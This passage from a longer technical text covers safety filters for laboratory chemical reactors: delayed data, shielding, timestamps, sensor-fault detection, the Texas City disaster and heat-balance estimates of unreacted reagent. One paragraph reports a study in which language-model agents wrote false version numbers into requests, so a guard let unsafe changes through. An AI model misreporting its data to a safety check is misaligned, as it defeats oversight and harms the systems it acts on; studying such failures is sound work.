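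The filter therefore has to limit the accumulation beforehand, while the temperature is still normal. It can pass a feed command if

Q_old + q_feed × (data age + decision + pump stop + command length) ≤ C × (T_max − T_high)

Q_old is the accumulation at the time of the last sample, and q_feed is the rate at which the feed adds potential heat, here 50 W. T_high, the highest temperature the contents could have now, is the reading plus an allowance for lag and other errors. The rule assumes that nothing has reacted since the last sample.

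In a normal run, the accumulation levels off at 15 kJ. If the latest result is five minutes old, the feed since then adds 15 kJ, and a request for five more minutes of feeding adds another 15 kJ. The total is 45 kJ, so the filter blocks an ordinary request that it would have passed with an up-to-date analysis.

If the filter can interrupt the pump at any time, the rule no longer depends on the command length. With 10 s allowed for the decision and the stop, the total is 30.5 kJ when the result arrives and reaches 40 kJ about three minutes later. The filter then has to pause the pump until the next result. A model of the reaction could justify a longer feed by estimating how much has reacted in the meantime, but that estimate would be wrong if the reaction had stalled, which is the case the limit is meant to protect against.

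### Shielding under delayed observation

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of this reasoning for systems that move in discrete steps. It treats safety as a game in which, each round, the environment makes a move, such as another car braking, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. Without delay, a computer can work out in advance which actions in each state will keep the system safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only those.

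With a delay of δ steps, the shield has an observation from δ steps ago and the δ actions sent since then. Many current states may be compatible with this information, and the shield allows a new action only if it is safe in all of them. To find these actions, the algorithm first solves the game for zero delay, then uses that solution to solve it for a delay of one step, and so on up to δ. At each step it discards states from which no safe action remains.

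In the running example with one-minute steps, the last analysis, now five minutes old, showed 15 kJ, and the filter has passed five minutes of feed since then. The current accumulation could be as high as 30 kJ. Another minute of feed would raise the upper end to 33 kJ, which the shield allows. If the last five commands had been two minutes of feed and three of pause, the upper end would be only 21 kJ. More accumulated reagent is always worse in this simple model, so the filter only has to track the upper end, and addition gives the same answer as the game. The game becomes necessary when different possible states require different actions, for example if overcooling is also dangerous.

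Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in a driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driver and delays of up to 1.5 s. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew and prevented collisions in every scenario with another car. In a pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no permitted action because the model rounded positions and speeds to a coarse grid, but no violation followed. In a simpler grid game, where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child, a delay of three steps cut the robot's score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

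Computing the shield for the car scenario took 13 s for a delay of one step, 48 s for two and 167 s for three. If the time kept growing at that rate, computing a shield for a five-minute delay would be feasible with one-minute steps (5 steps) but not with five-second steps (60 steps).

Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the method to shields that store only some of the recent actions. A shield that has no record of the last five commands has to assume the worst case for them. In the running example, it could accept a five-minute-old result only if it was at most 25 kJ, even if the pump had been idle the whole time. The thesis also lists the method's main weaknesses. The method needs a deterministic model, it can be too cautious to be useful, and the shield's behaviour is undefined if the real system does something the model rules out. An unexpected side reaction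 would be one example.

In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) use continuous time rather than discrete steps to study commands that take effect only after a delay, which is equivalent to receiving observations late. They prove that no algorithm can solve this problem in general if the number of pending commands is unlimited, but that existing software can solve it if the number has a fixed bound. This is a reason to limit how many commands a laboratory program may queue. In their example, a controller has to push a box off a conveyor belt at the right station. If the box spends 8 to 10 s at each station, a push scheduled 22 s ahead always works. With the same delay but a wider range of 6 to 10 s, no schedule is certain to work.

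Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, compensate for delay by predicting the state at the time a command will take effect. They apply the safety condition to the predicted state, with an allowance for prediction error, and demonstrate the method on a model of adaptive cruise control. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, add limits on rates of change, which require the shield to store past states. For example, a limit on the heating rate requires one past state.

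None of these experiments involved a chemical reaction. The guarantees also depend on a correct upper bound for the delay, so anyone using them in a filter has to know how old its data are.

### Old values that look current

OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial devices and software, can attach two timestamps to a value. The device provides the source timestamp, which should give the time when the value or its status last changed, according to the OPC Foundation's *7.11.3 SourceTimestamp*. The software that passes the value on provides the server timestamp, which gives the time when it received the value or determined that the value was accurate.

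The OPC Foundation's *7.11.4 ServerTimestamp* gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second but reports only changes, and last reported one three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, the server renews its timestamp every half second, because no report means no change. This is reasonable if the device works, but if its sensor program freezes while the connection stays up, the value will look half a second old indefinitely. The source timestamp doesn't show whether this has happened, since an old one could mean a steady temperature or a failed sensor. A counter that the device increases with every new measurement would distinguish the two.

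A filter can also request a value no older than a given age. But under the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*, a server that cannot meet the request returns its "best effort" value instead of rejecting the request. The filter therefore has to check the age of every value and treat any that are too old as missing. The age of an analyser result should be measured from when the sample left the vessel. If the software timestamps the result when the analysis finishes, a five-minute-old sample appears to be new.

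Clocks can also disagree. In the running example, a 25 s offset, like the one in the AEGIS experiments, leaves 1.25 kJ of feed unaccounted for, or 12.5 K of heating at 0.5 K/s. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a monitor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without knowing the delay. It splits the delay into a constant part, which is the same for all signals, and a varying part, called jitter. If the "stirrer on" signal arrives two seconds before the "pump on" signal and the jitter is at most half a second, the stirrer started 1.5 to 2.5 s before the pump, however long the constant delay was. The method does not account for clock drift, and it does not apply directly if the two signals have different constant delays.

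When an AI agent plans the experiment, its own account of how fresh its data are can also be unreliable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated computer-administration tasks in which a record could change between the model reading it and acting on it. Each record had a version number, and a guard blocked the action if the number had changed. When the guard relied on the version number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Some models often wrote a number other than the one they had read, and the guard let the action through if the record had meanwhile reached that number. When the guard instead used the number the software had logged when the model read the record, there were no unsafe changes in the same test.

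The stricter guard also blocked 80% of actions in a scripted test where the intervening change was harmless. A guard that rechecked the safety conditions at execution blocked none of these, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover. A reactor's temperature changes constantly, so a filter that rejected every command whose underlying reading had since changed would reject nearly all commands. The filter can avoid this by rechecking the accumulation rule just before the pump starts, using its own log to determine the data's age.

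## How can a filter tell that a sensor has drifted or failed?

A reading can arrive on time, with a correct timestamp, and still be wrong. Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025), in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, name bias, drift, degraded performance, freezing and calibration error as the most common sensor faults. Bias is a constant error, also called an offset. On a laboratory reactor, these and a few related faults can mislead a filter:

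| Fault | A typical cause | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | A mistake during calibration | Wrong by a constant amount |
| Drift | Heat slowly alters a thermocouple's metal, or deposits build up on a pH electrode | The error grows over hours or months |
| Frozen value | A crashed program keeps sending the last number | Never changes |
| Noise | A loose connection, or interference from a motor | Scatters more than usual |
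| Open circuit | A broken wire | Jumps to the top or bottom of the range |
| Probe out of the liquid | Too little liquid, or a probe that someone has lifted | Shows the gas temperature and responds slowly |
| Plugged pressure line | Solids in the tube between vessel and gauge | Stays near the trapped pressure |

A thermometer that reads low is more dangerous than one that reads high, because a low reading leads the filter to allow too much reagent. When a thermocouple breaks, some electronics send the reading to the bottom of its range, and a filter that only enforces a maximum temperature would then treat the vessel as cold.

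### Readings that physics rules out

The simplest check is whether a reading lies within the range the instrument and process allow. Many industrial sensors send a current of 4 mA for their lowest value and 20 mA for their highest. A broken wire carries no current, so the software can tell it apart from a real low reading.

A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast to be real. Suppose the thermometer in the running example jumps by 20 K in one second. The cause is almost certainly electrical, because heating the contents that much takes 20 kJ, so the reaction would have to release 20 kW, 400 times its normal 50 W. The thermometer's lag makes the jump even less believable. With a time constant of 20 s, the reading can climb by 20 K per second only if the liquid is 400 K hotter than the reading.

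The limit on the rate of change has to be higher than the rate of a real runaway, which peaks at 0.3 to 0.9 K/s in the running example. A limit of 2 K/s would be high enough, but a decomposition could heat the contents even faster, so a sudden rise that exceeds the limit may still be real and deserves attention. The limit does not catch drift, because a thermometer whose reading falls by 5 K over a week changes by less than 0.00001 K/s.

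The filter can detect a frozen value by checking for missing noise. A working sensor's readings scatter slightly even at a steady temperature. With independent random noise of 0.05 K, a resolution of 0.01 K and one reading per second, five identical readings in a row occur by chance once or twice a day. Ten in a row practically never occur. The test fails if the software rounds to 0.1 K or smooths the signal, because a working sensor can then repeat the same value for minutes. It can also miss a plugged pressure line, because the gauge's electronics still add noise to the reading of the trapped pressure.

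A small deliberate change is a stronger test. If the filter lowers the jacket temperature by 2 K while the reaction continues at a steady rate, the contents should cool by about 1.3 K in 200 s. A thermometer that shows no change is either stuck at one reading or out of the liquid. The same test works on a pressure gauge if the pressure in the vessel depends on temperature.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

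None of these checks detects a reading that is 5 K too low but still plausible. A second thermometer can, because the two readings will differ, although the difference does not show which one is wrong. A filter that enforces an upper limit can use the higher reading, but it will then stop whenever either thermometer reads falsely high.

With three thermometers, the filter can act when any two of them exceed the limit. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. Suppose each thermometer has a probability p = 0.01 of having failed in a way that hides an overheated vessel. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two have failed is

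3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single thermometer. Acting on the higher of two readings would be safer still, because both would have to fail, with a probability of 0.0001. But if each thermometer also had a 1% chance of reading falsely high, that arrangement would cause a false alarm in almost 2% of cases, compared with 0.03% for two-out-of-three voting.

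The calculation changes if one event can disable all three sensors, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose 5% of failures are of this kind. They add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the failure probability, more than all the independent failures together. The total is just under 0.0008, so using three sensors instead of one reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 13, not 34. Adding two more sensors and requiring three votes out of five would reduce the total to about 0.0005. Halving the common-cause share would do almost as well without extra sensors.

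Three probes in one glass pocket of a laboratory reactor share the same air gap. Three probes calibrated against the same faulty reference share its error, and three that report through one interface all fail if it fails. In the sulfonation accident where the stirrer did not reach the liquid, three thermometers in the cold lower layer would have agreed with one another. Probes at different heights would have revealed the problem, and a measurement that works on a different principle might have too.

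### Separating control sensors from safety sensors

In the process industry, the IEC 61511 standard covers safety instrumented systems, which automatically bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Such a system is normally separate from the ordinary control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists reducing common-cause failures as the first reason for this. Separation also lets engineers change the control system without affecting the safety system, simplifies testing and improves cybersecurity. Clause 11.2 of the standard requires engineers to consider separation along the whole chain, including the sensors, wiring, logic and the valves or other devices that act on the process.

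The standard does not prohibit sharing. *Why sharing components between SIS BPCS is not a good idea*, from the safety consultancy exida, explains that clause 11 sets constraints on shared devices. *Field Device Sharing Between Control and Safety Systems* (2011), from the control system maker Emerson, reports that many existing plants send one sensor's signal to both the control and safety systems, sometimes to save on equipment and installation.

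The standard's title (IEC, 2003) refers to the "process industry sector". A chemical company may apply the standard to its pilot plant, but a small reactor in a research laboratory does not obviously belong to that sector. For most such laboratories, the standard is better read as engineering guidance than as a binding rule.

In the running example, suppose the temperature controller and the filter share a thermometer that has drifted to read 5 K low. The controller lets the contents warm to 65 °C to keep the reading at 60 °C, so the drift never appears in the reading. A separate thermometer for the filter would read 65 °C.

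### Comparing readings with a model

Even without a second thermometer, the fault shows in the jacket temperature. At steady state, the jacket must be 10 K cooler than the contents to remove 50 W. The contents are at 65 °C, so the controller sets the jacket to 55 °C. But the thermometer reads 60 °C, so the filter's heat balance predicts a jacket temperature of 50 °C. The 5 K difference is a residual, which is the difference between a measurement and the value predicted from other measurements or a model.

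A stalling reaction can produce the same residual. If the thermometer is correct but only half of the incoming reagent reacts, the reaction releases 25 W, and the controller again sets the jacket to 55 °C. The filter therefore receives the same readings whether the contents are 5 K too hot or unreacted reagent is accumulating. In the second case, the heat that the reagent could still release grows at 25 W, which adds 15 kJ in ten minutes and raises T_cf by 15 K. The residual can reveal a problem, but the filter needs another measurement to identify which one it is.

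Residuals also vary at random, so the filter needs a rule for when one is too large. Suppose a residual has a standard deviation of 1 K and the filter calculates it once a minute. An alarm set at 3.1 K would go off by chance about once every 17 hours of operation. If an offset of 1 K appeared, this alarm would take 56 minutes on average to detect it, longer than the 40-minute feed.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small persistent errors sooner by adding them up:

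S_new = max(0, S_old + r − k)

Here r is the latest residual and k is an allowance for noise. The sum returns to zero when residuals are small and climbs when they stay above k. With k = 0.5 K and an alarm at a sum of 5 K, false alarms occur about once every 15 hours, but the average time to detect a 1 K offset falls to about ten minutes. These figures assume that residuals are independent and normally distributed, and that errors occur in only one direction. To detect errors in the other direction, the filter runs a second sum with the sign of r reversed, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

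The generalised likelihood ratio test does not need a value of k chosen for a particular offset. At every step, the software considers each possible starting time for a fault and finds the constant offset that best fits the residuals since then. It then calculates how much better this offset explains the data than no fault at all. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the score for a fault that started m readings ago is

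G = (sum of the last m residuals)² / (2σ²m)

and the test uses the highest score over all values of m. Ten residuals that average 1 K give G = 10² / (2 × 10) = 5. An offset of 1 K then makes the data e⁵, or about 150, times as probable as no fault would. A single residual of 3.2 K gives almost the same score, so one test can detect both a sudden large error and a small lasting one. The alarm threshold has to allow for the many starting times that the test tries. To look for drift, the software can fit a slope instead of a constant.

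*Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Safety-Critical Chemical Reactors* (2023) reports an experiment that applied this test to a real reaction, the oxidation of 3-picoline with hydrogen peroxide. The reaction gives off a lot of heat, and the peroxide can decompose and release oxygen. The team measured how fast the reaction ran, built a model from the results and calculated residuals for two faults, a wrong coolant temperature at the inlet and a wrong concentration in the feed. They set the threshold from the residual data, and the software detected and identified faults while the reaction was running. The team knew of no earlier experiment of this kind on a nonlinear chemical reaction. The experiment supports the method in general, but neither fault was in a sensor and the conference abstract gives no detection times, so it doesn't show how quickly the method would find a drifting thermometer.

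### Working out which sensor is wrong

To determine which readings are still usable, a filter must identify a fault as well as detect it. One way to do this is to run a bank of observers, which are calculations that run alongside the process and use measurements to infer something about its state. Each observer responds to only one fault, so the one that responds identifies the fault.

Venkateswaran and Kravaris designed such a bank for a closely related peroxide oxidation in a continuously fed stirred reactor. An analyser measures the concentration of the pyridine compound being oxidised, and two thermometers measure the temperatures of the reactor's contents and jacket. The analyser may drift, and the coolant may arrive at the wrong temperature. The reaction rate is also uncertain.

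The first observer estimates the analyser's drift without knowing the reaction rate. It relies on the sum

c + ρc_p T / |ΔH|

where c is the concentration, ρc_p is the heat capacity per litre and ΔH is the heat of reaction per mole. When some of the compound reacts, c falls, but the heat released raises the second term by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. Only the flow through the reactor and the heat lost to the jacket can change it. The observer calculates both effects from the known flow rate and the two thermometers, and any remaining difference is the analyser's error.

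The second observer estimates the error in the coolant temperature from a heat balance on the jacket. It does not use the analyser, so the analyser's drift cannot affect it. In this design, an observer that must ignore a fault affecting only one sensor cannot use that sensor at all. Each additional fault it must ignore therefore leaves it with fewer measurements, and eventually too few.

The drift appears in the first observer's output immediately, but so does any error in its starting value. That error fades with a time constant equal to the reactor volume divided by the flow rate (50 minutes in this example), and the designer cannot make it fade faster. The designer must also specify in advance whether a fault is a step or a steady ramp. *Disturbance decoupled functional observers for fault estimation in nonlinear systems* (2023) shows that an observer built for ramps also detects steps,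 so one design can cover both drift and a sudden offset.

Venkateswaran and Kravaris demonstrated the bank of observers in a simulation where the thermometers never failed. If the reactor thermometer suddenly read 5 K low and the liquid had a heat capacity of 4 kJ per litre per kelvin, the first observer would initially indicate an analyser error of 0.125 moles per litre. The second observer would also respond, because it uses the same thermometer. Simultaneous alarms from both observers would therefore suggest a faulty thermometer, although analyser drift combined with a coolant fault could look similar.

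When the equations are too complicated to solve during an experiment, software can learn how the sensors' readings relate to one another. Riva (2025) did this for simulated accidents in a nuclear reactor fuelled with molten salt. Earlier studies with the same modelling methods had assumed that sensors never malfunction. Riva used four thermometers outside the core to predict the readings of fifteen inside it, where the harsh conditions make failure more likely. If a reading differs too much from the prediction, given the prediction's uncertainty, the sensor is probably faulty, and the software can use the prediction instead of the reading.

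The laboratory equivalent would be a thermometer on the outer wall, whose reading is used to predict that of the probe in the liquid. Because the two are in different surroundings, one deposit or leak is less likely to disable both. But Riva assumed that only one sensor fails, and that it fails at the start of the accident. A relationship learned from normal runs also may not hold in a runaway, so a correct reading could look faulty just when the filter needs it.

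### Pressure as a check on temperature

In a closed vessel, a pressure gauge can check the thermometer, because a solvent's vapour pressure depends on its temperature. Suppose the liquid in the running example is mostly heptane, which boils at 98 °C. Its vapour pressure is about 28 kPa at 60 °C and 40 kPa at 70 °C. If someone sealed the vessel at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure, the gas space also contains nitrogen at about 97 kPa, and the nitrogen's pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. The expected total is

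P = 97 kPa × (T + 273) / 293 + vapour pressure at T

which gives about 138 kPa at 60 °C and 154 kPa at 70 °C.

Now suppose the thermometer reads 60 °C but the gauge reads 154 kPa. The thermometer may be reading 10 K low, or it may be correct and the reaction may have produced gas. In a gas space of 500 mL, the extra 16 kPa corresponds to only 2.9 millimoles, or about 70 mL of gas at room temperature. Decomposition typically produces gas, so a filter that treated the mismatch as a sensor fault could miss the start of a dangerous reaction. If the filter instead accepted the thermometer reading and the thermometer was wrong, the contents would be 10 K closer to their limit than the filter calculated.

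The pressure gauge or the model may also be at fault. Adding 50 mL of liquid compresses the nitrogen into a smaller space and raises the pressure by about 12 kPa, as much as 8 K of heating would. Dissolved substances lower the solvent's vapour pressure. The filter therefore has to update its prediction as the pump runs. The check does not work in a vessel open to the atmosphere, because the pressure stays the same.

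Cooling can separate some of these explanations, because vapour condenses and most gases from a reaction do not. Suppose the vessel cools until the thermometer reads 40 °C, where the model predicts 116 kPa. If the thermometer still reads 10 K low, the gauge will show about 125 kPa, and the mismatch will shrink from 16 to 10 kPa. If the reaction produced gas and then stopped, the gauge will show about 130 kPa, a mismatch of 15 kPa. If gas production continues, the mismatch may grow instead.

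A gauge that reads 16 kPa too high would look almost the same as gas that has stopped forming. The laboratory can rule out a gauge error before the run by checking that the gauge shows atmospheric pressure when the vessel is open. The gauge can still drift during the run, so this check only reduces the doubt.

### The level transmitter at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during a startup. The escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how a level transmitter showed a falling level while the tower was filling.

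The tower was 52 m tall, but the transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. It measured the force on a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and seems to weigh less as the liquid rises around it. CCPS's *Instrumentation* (2007) explains that once liquid covers the displacer completely, the force depends only on the liquid's density, not its level. As the liquid warms and becomes less dense, it supports the displacer less, and the instrument shows a falling level.

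To confirm this, CSB tested the transmitter in three liquids of different densities. Fully submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705, and 78% in one with a specific gravity of 0.55. The liquid in the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.67 when cold and 0.55 at 149 °C, the temperature at the bottom when the tower overflowed. The transmitter's calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. With a correct calibration for the hot liquid, a submerged transmitter would have read 100% or more throughout, which would at least have shown that the liquid had reached the top of the measured span.

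Operators had reported before the startup that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, which should have meant 2.7 m of liquid, but the actual level was 4 m. An alarm connected to the transmitter had sounded at 72%. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but worn and misaligned parts probably jammed it.

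The day crew resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about where to send the product, the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve shut while feed continued to enter and a furnace heated the tower. CSB later calculated the actual levels:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
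| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight helped push open the relief valves. They discharged into a drum with an open stack, which overflowed. The vapour ignited six minutes later.

The operator believed the reading because the level normally fell as the tower warmed up. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm the reading. High levels had also become routine, since crews had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, had been too dirty inside to see through for years.

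If the transmitter, the alarm and the sight glass had each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would have failed together once in a million startups. But technicians could work safely on all three only if isolation valves sealed them off from the tower, and those valves leaked. The leaks had kept technicians from repairing the transmitter, making further repairs to the alarm and, probably, cleaning the sight glass. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and the sight glass before the startup, but did not then repair or clean either instrument. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the disaster as a whole to failings throughout the company.

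Another alarm, on the overflow drum, had passed its tests even though its float probably had a hole in it. Technicians tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but not that the float would rise with the liquid. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it tests a thermometer by feeding an artificial signal into the electronics, because the signal bypasses the probe.

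A filter with only the simple checks would have accepted the transmitter's reading, which stayed within its range, changed slowly and was not frozen. The flow meters offered a better check. The feed of about 20,000 barrels a day was enough to raise the level by 11.8 m per hour with the outlet shut. The outlet meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even with that error, the calculated level would have risen by 9.3 m per hour. At that rate, liquid would have filled the transmitter's 1.5 m span in about ten minutes, yet the reading did not rise. Some of the liquid might have gone into pipes and other equipment, but that could not explain why the reading fell for three hours.

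The control system displayed the flow in and the flow out on separate screens and did not calculate the balance, and the startup procedure did not tell the operator to calculate it. After a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, where the level, flow and valve-position readings had all misled the operators, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended that control systems display such balances.

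## How can a filter estimate what no sensor measures?

A flow balance would have exposed the false level reading at Texas City. A safety filter can use a heat balance in the same way to estimate how much unreacted reagent has built up. It subtracts the heat released so far from the total heat that the reagent pumped in could release.

Schuler and Schmidt (1992), in *Calorimetric-state estimators for chemical reactor diagnosis and control*, reviewed estimators of this type. They use the conservation of energy and of each substance to calculate the heat production and the conversion, which is the fraction of a reactant that has reacted. They don't require knowledge of the reaction's kinetics (how its rate depends on temperature and concentration), so they suit a research laboratory, where the reaction may be new.

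### From jacket temperature to T_cf

The heat balance from the running example, solved for the unknown heat release, is

q_rx = C dT/dt + UA(T − T_j)

Adding this up from the start of the feed gives the total heat released so far:

Q_rx = C × (T_now − T_start) + UA × (average of T − T_j) × elapsed time

The first term is the heat stored in the contents. Calculating it requires only two temperatures, not the noisy slope dT/dt. The second term is the heat that has left through the wall.

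Suppose the feed has run for 20 minutes and delivered reagent worth 60 kJ. The contents have stayed at 60 °C, so the first term is zero. The jacket has averaged 53.3 °C, which is 6.67 K colder, and the heat released is 5 × 6.67 × 1,200 = 40,000 J, or 40 kJ. Two thirds of the reagent fed so far has therefore reacted, or one third of the full charge. The rest follows by subtraction:

Q_acc = 60 − 40 = 20 kJ

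T_cf = 60 + 20 / 1.0 = 80 °C

The limit of 100 °C leaves room for another 20 kJ of unreacted reagent, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds of feed.

### A test with propionic anhydride and 2-butanol

Ubrich and colleagues used this method to control a real feed. They first had to measure the heat of reaction. A batch run in the calorimeter gave 52.5 kJ per mole, but spectroscopic measurements showed that only 90% of the material had reacted, even after about 20 hours. Correcting for the incomplete reaction and the heat absorbed by mixing raised the value to 62.5 kJ per mole.

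For the main experiment, the researchers put four moles of propionic anhydride into the calorimeter at 70 °C and fed in 2-butanol. Every 8 seconds, a separate computer read the temperatures of the contents and the jacket and the weight of butanol delivered. The interval let the balance settle after each pump stroke. The computer then updated the heat released, the conversion and T_cf. It was, in effect, a safety filter for the pump, stopping it whenever T_cf came within 1 K of the highest safe temperature, 132 °C.

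The starting charge already contained enough butanol to bring T_cf to that threshold. The controller kept T_cf there until too little unreacted material remained to reach the threshold. The method achieved 20% more conversion than the fastest constant feed that would have stayed within the same limit. A constant feed has to be slow enough for the most dangerous moment, so it is slower than necessary the rest of the time.

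Ubrich and colleagues compared the conversion calculated during the run with two other values, one recalculated afterwards from the calorimeter data and one simulated from the known kinetics. The three differed by about 5% at most. The simulation is the more independent check, since the other two values both come from the same heat measurements.

An error of five percentage points in conversion would still shift T_cf by about 8 K, which is large compared with the 1 K margin. The error corresponds to 0.2 moles, or 12.5 kJ, and the final mixture, which weighed about 0.8 kg, had a heat capacity of roughly 1.6 kJ/K. The experiment also didn't include a cooling failure, so it didn't show whether the temperature would stop at the calculated T_cf.

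Ubrich and colleagues expect an error of about 10% on industrial equipment because the values of the heat capacity, the density and U are uncertain. In their own work, the main difficulties were correcting for the heat effects of the feed and finding the baseline, the signal the instrument would give without a reaction. Vapour condensed on the calorimeter's unheated lid and dripped back colder, and they adjusted the correction for this by trial and error. They recommend setting the limit on T_cf below the true maximum and overestimating the starting amounts if these are in doubt.

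A 10% error in the heat released can cause a much larger percentage error in the accumulation, because the accumulation is a small difference between two large numbers. At the end of a normal feed in the running example, 120 kJ has gone in, 105 kJ has been released and 15 kJ remains. A 10% error in the 105 kJ, in either direction, would put the estimated accumulation at 4.5 or 25.5 kJ.

### Errors that hide accumulation

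Now suppose that UA has been 4 W/K since the start of the feed, perhaps because of a deposit on the wall, while the filter still uses 5. The true state is the same as before, with 60 kJ fed and 40 kJ released. The jacket has had to average 8.33 K below the contents to remove that heat. The filter calculates 5 × 8.33 × 1,200 = 50 kJ released, 10 kJ accumulated and a T_cf of 70 °C, but the true T_cf is 80 °C. It would then allow another 30 kJ of feed. If none of that reacted, the true T_cf would be 110 °C.

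Several other errors have the same effect. These are the values of T_cf that the filter would calculate in this situation, where the correct value is 80 °C:

| Error in the heat balance | Calculated T_cf |
|---|---|
| UA is 4 W/K, but the filter uses 5 W/K | 70 °C |
| The filter's heat of reaction is 16% too low | 70 °C |
| The thermometer in the contents reads 1 K high | 75 °C |
| The filter ignores 2 W of heat from the stirrer | 78 °C |
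| The filter ignores 2 W of heat lost to the room | 82 °C |
| The filter ignores that 50 g of reagent entered at 20 °C | 84 °C |

Ubrich and colleagues would have made the 16% error if they had used their uncorrected value of 52.5 kJ per mole. In the other rows, any heat source missing from the balance is counted as reaction progress, which makes T_cf too low. A missing heat loss makes T_cf too high, which is safe but slows the work. If the mixture thickens, the stirrer does more work and UA falls, so two unsafe errors grow at the same time.

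When a filter calculates T_cf from the heat released, the dangerous thermometer error is a reading that is too high, whereas for a simple temperature limit it is one that is too low. A reading 1 K too high raises the calculated T_cf by 1 K, but it also adds 5 W to the calculated heat release, which gradually lowers it. The two effects cancel after 200 seconds. The calculated T_cf then falls further and further below the true value, and is 11 K too low by the end of the 40-minute feed. A filter that uses the higher of two thermometer readings to enforce a temperature limit therefore has to use the lower one to calculate the heat released.

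The filter can sometimes detect an error in the heat balance, because the reaction cannot release more heat than the reagent fed so far can produce. In a normal run with 15 kJ accumulated and the wrong UA, the calculated release exceeds this limit after about 25 minutes. With a steady 20 kJ accumulated, this takes over 33 minutes. Above 24 kJ, it does not happen before the feed ends, so the check misses the error in the runs with the most unreacted reagent.

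A more reliable precaution is to calculate with the lowest plausible UA. If the filter assumes 4 W/K and the true value is 5 W/K, it estimates that a normal run has released only 84 kJ of the actual 105 kJ. It then calculates a T_cf of 96 °C at the end of the feed, when the true value is 75 °C. The run can finish, but only 4 K of margin remains for all other errors.

### What the temperatures can determine

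The filter cannot detect a change in UA from steady temperatures alone. Suppose the thermometers show a steady 60 °C in the vessel and 50 °C in the jacket. A reaction that releases 50 W through a wall with UA = 5 W/K produces these readings, and so does one that releases 40 W through a wall with UA = 4 W/K. Averaging more readings does not help, because both cases produce the same ones. Control engineers call a quantity observable if the measurements and known inputs are enough, in principle, to determine it. With steady temperatures, the filter can determine the heat release if UA is known, or UA if the heat release is known, but it cannot determine both.

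One solution is to measure UA when the heat release is known. Before the feed starts, there is no reaction, so a 10 W electric heater in the vessel should change the temperature difference across the wall by 2 K if UA is 5 W/K and by 2.5 K if it is 4 W/K. This test does not detect later changes in UA.

A second heat balance, on the jacket liquid, works throughout the run. Dividing the heat that the liquid carries away by the temperature difference across the wall gives UA. The method is less precise on a small reactor. If 1.2 litres of water flow through the jacket per minute, 50 W warms the water by only 0.6 K, and an error of 0.1 K in that temperature rise changes the calculated heat by 8 W.

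The filter can also disturb the system to estimate UA. If the jacket becomes 2 K colder while the reaction continues at the same rate, the contents cool by 0.52 K in the first minute with UA at 5 W/K and by 0.43 K at 4 W/K. The difference is small, but repeated changes make it easier to separate from noise. Ubrich and colleagues mention methods that oscillate the jacket temperature for this purpose, though these methods were not yet common.

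If none of this is possible, the estimator needs assumptions. *A new approach to the joined estimation of the heat generated* describes a chain of observers for a polymerisation that estimates UA first and then the reaction heat. It uses only the balance around the reactor, so it does not need the jacket flow rate. But the designer has to specify how UA and the reaction heat can change over time, and the estimates depend on whether that specification is right.

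The accumulation is harder to observe than either of these, because unreacted reagent does not affect any temperature until it reacts. The filter can only calculate it by adding the reagent fed and subtracting the reagent consumed since the start of the run, and no later reading corrects a wrong starting amount. If an earlier run left enough reagent in the vessel to release 10 kJ, the filter's estimate of T_cf will be 10 K too low throughout the run.

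A model that links the accumulation to the heat release can remove this limitation. When the other reactant is in excess, the heat release is often roughly proportional to the amount of unreacted reagent. If the pump pauses, the heat release then decays exponentially, with a time constant of

Q_acc / q_rx

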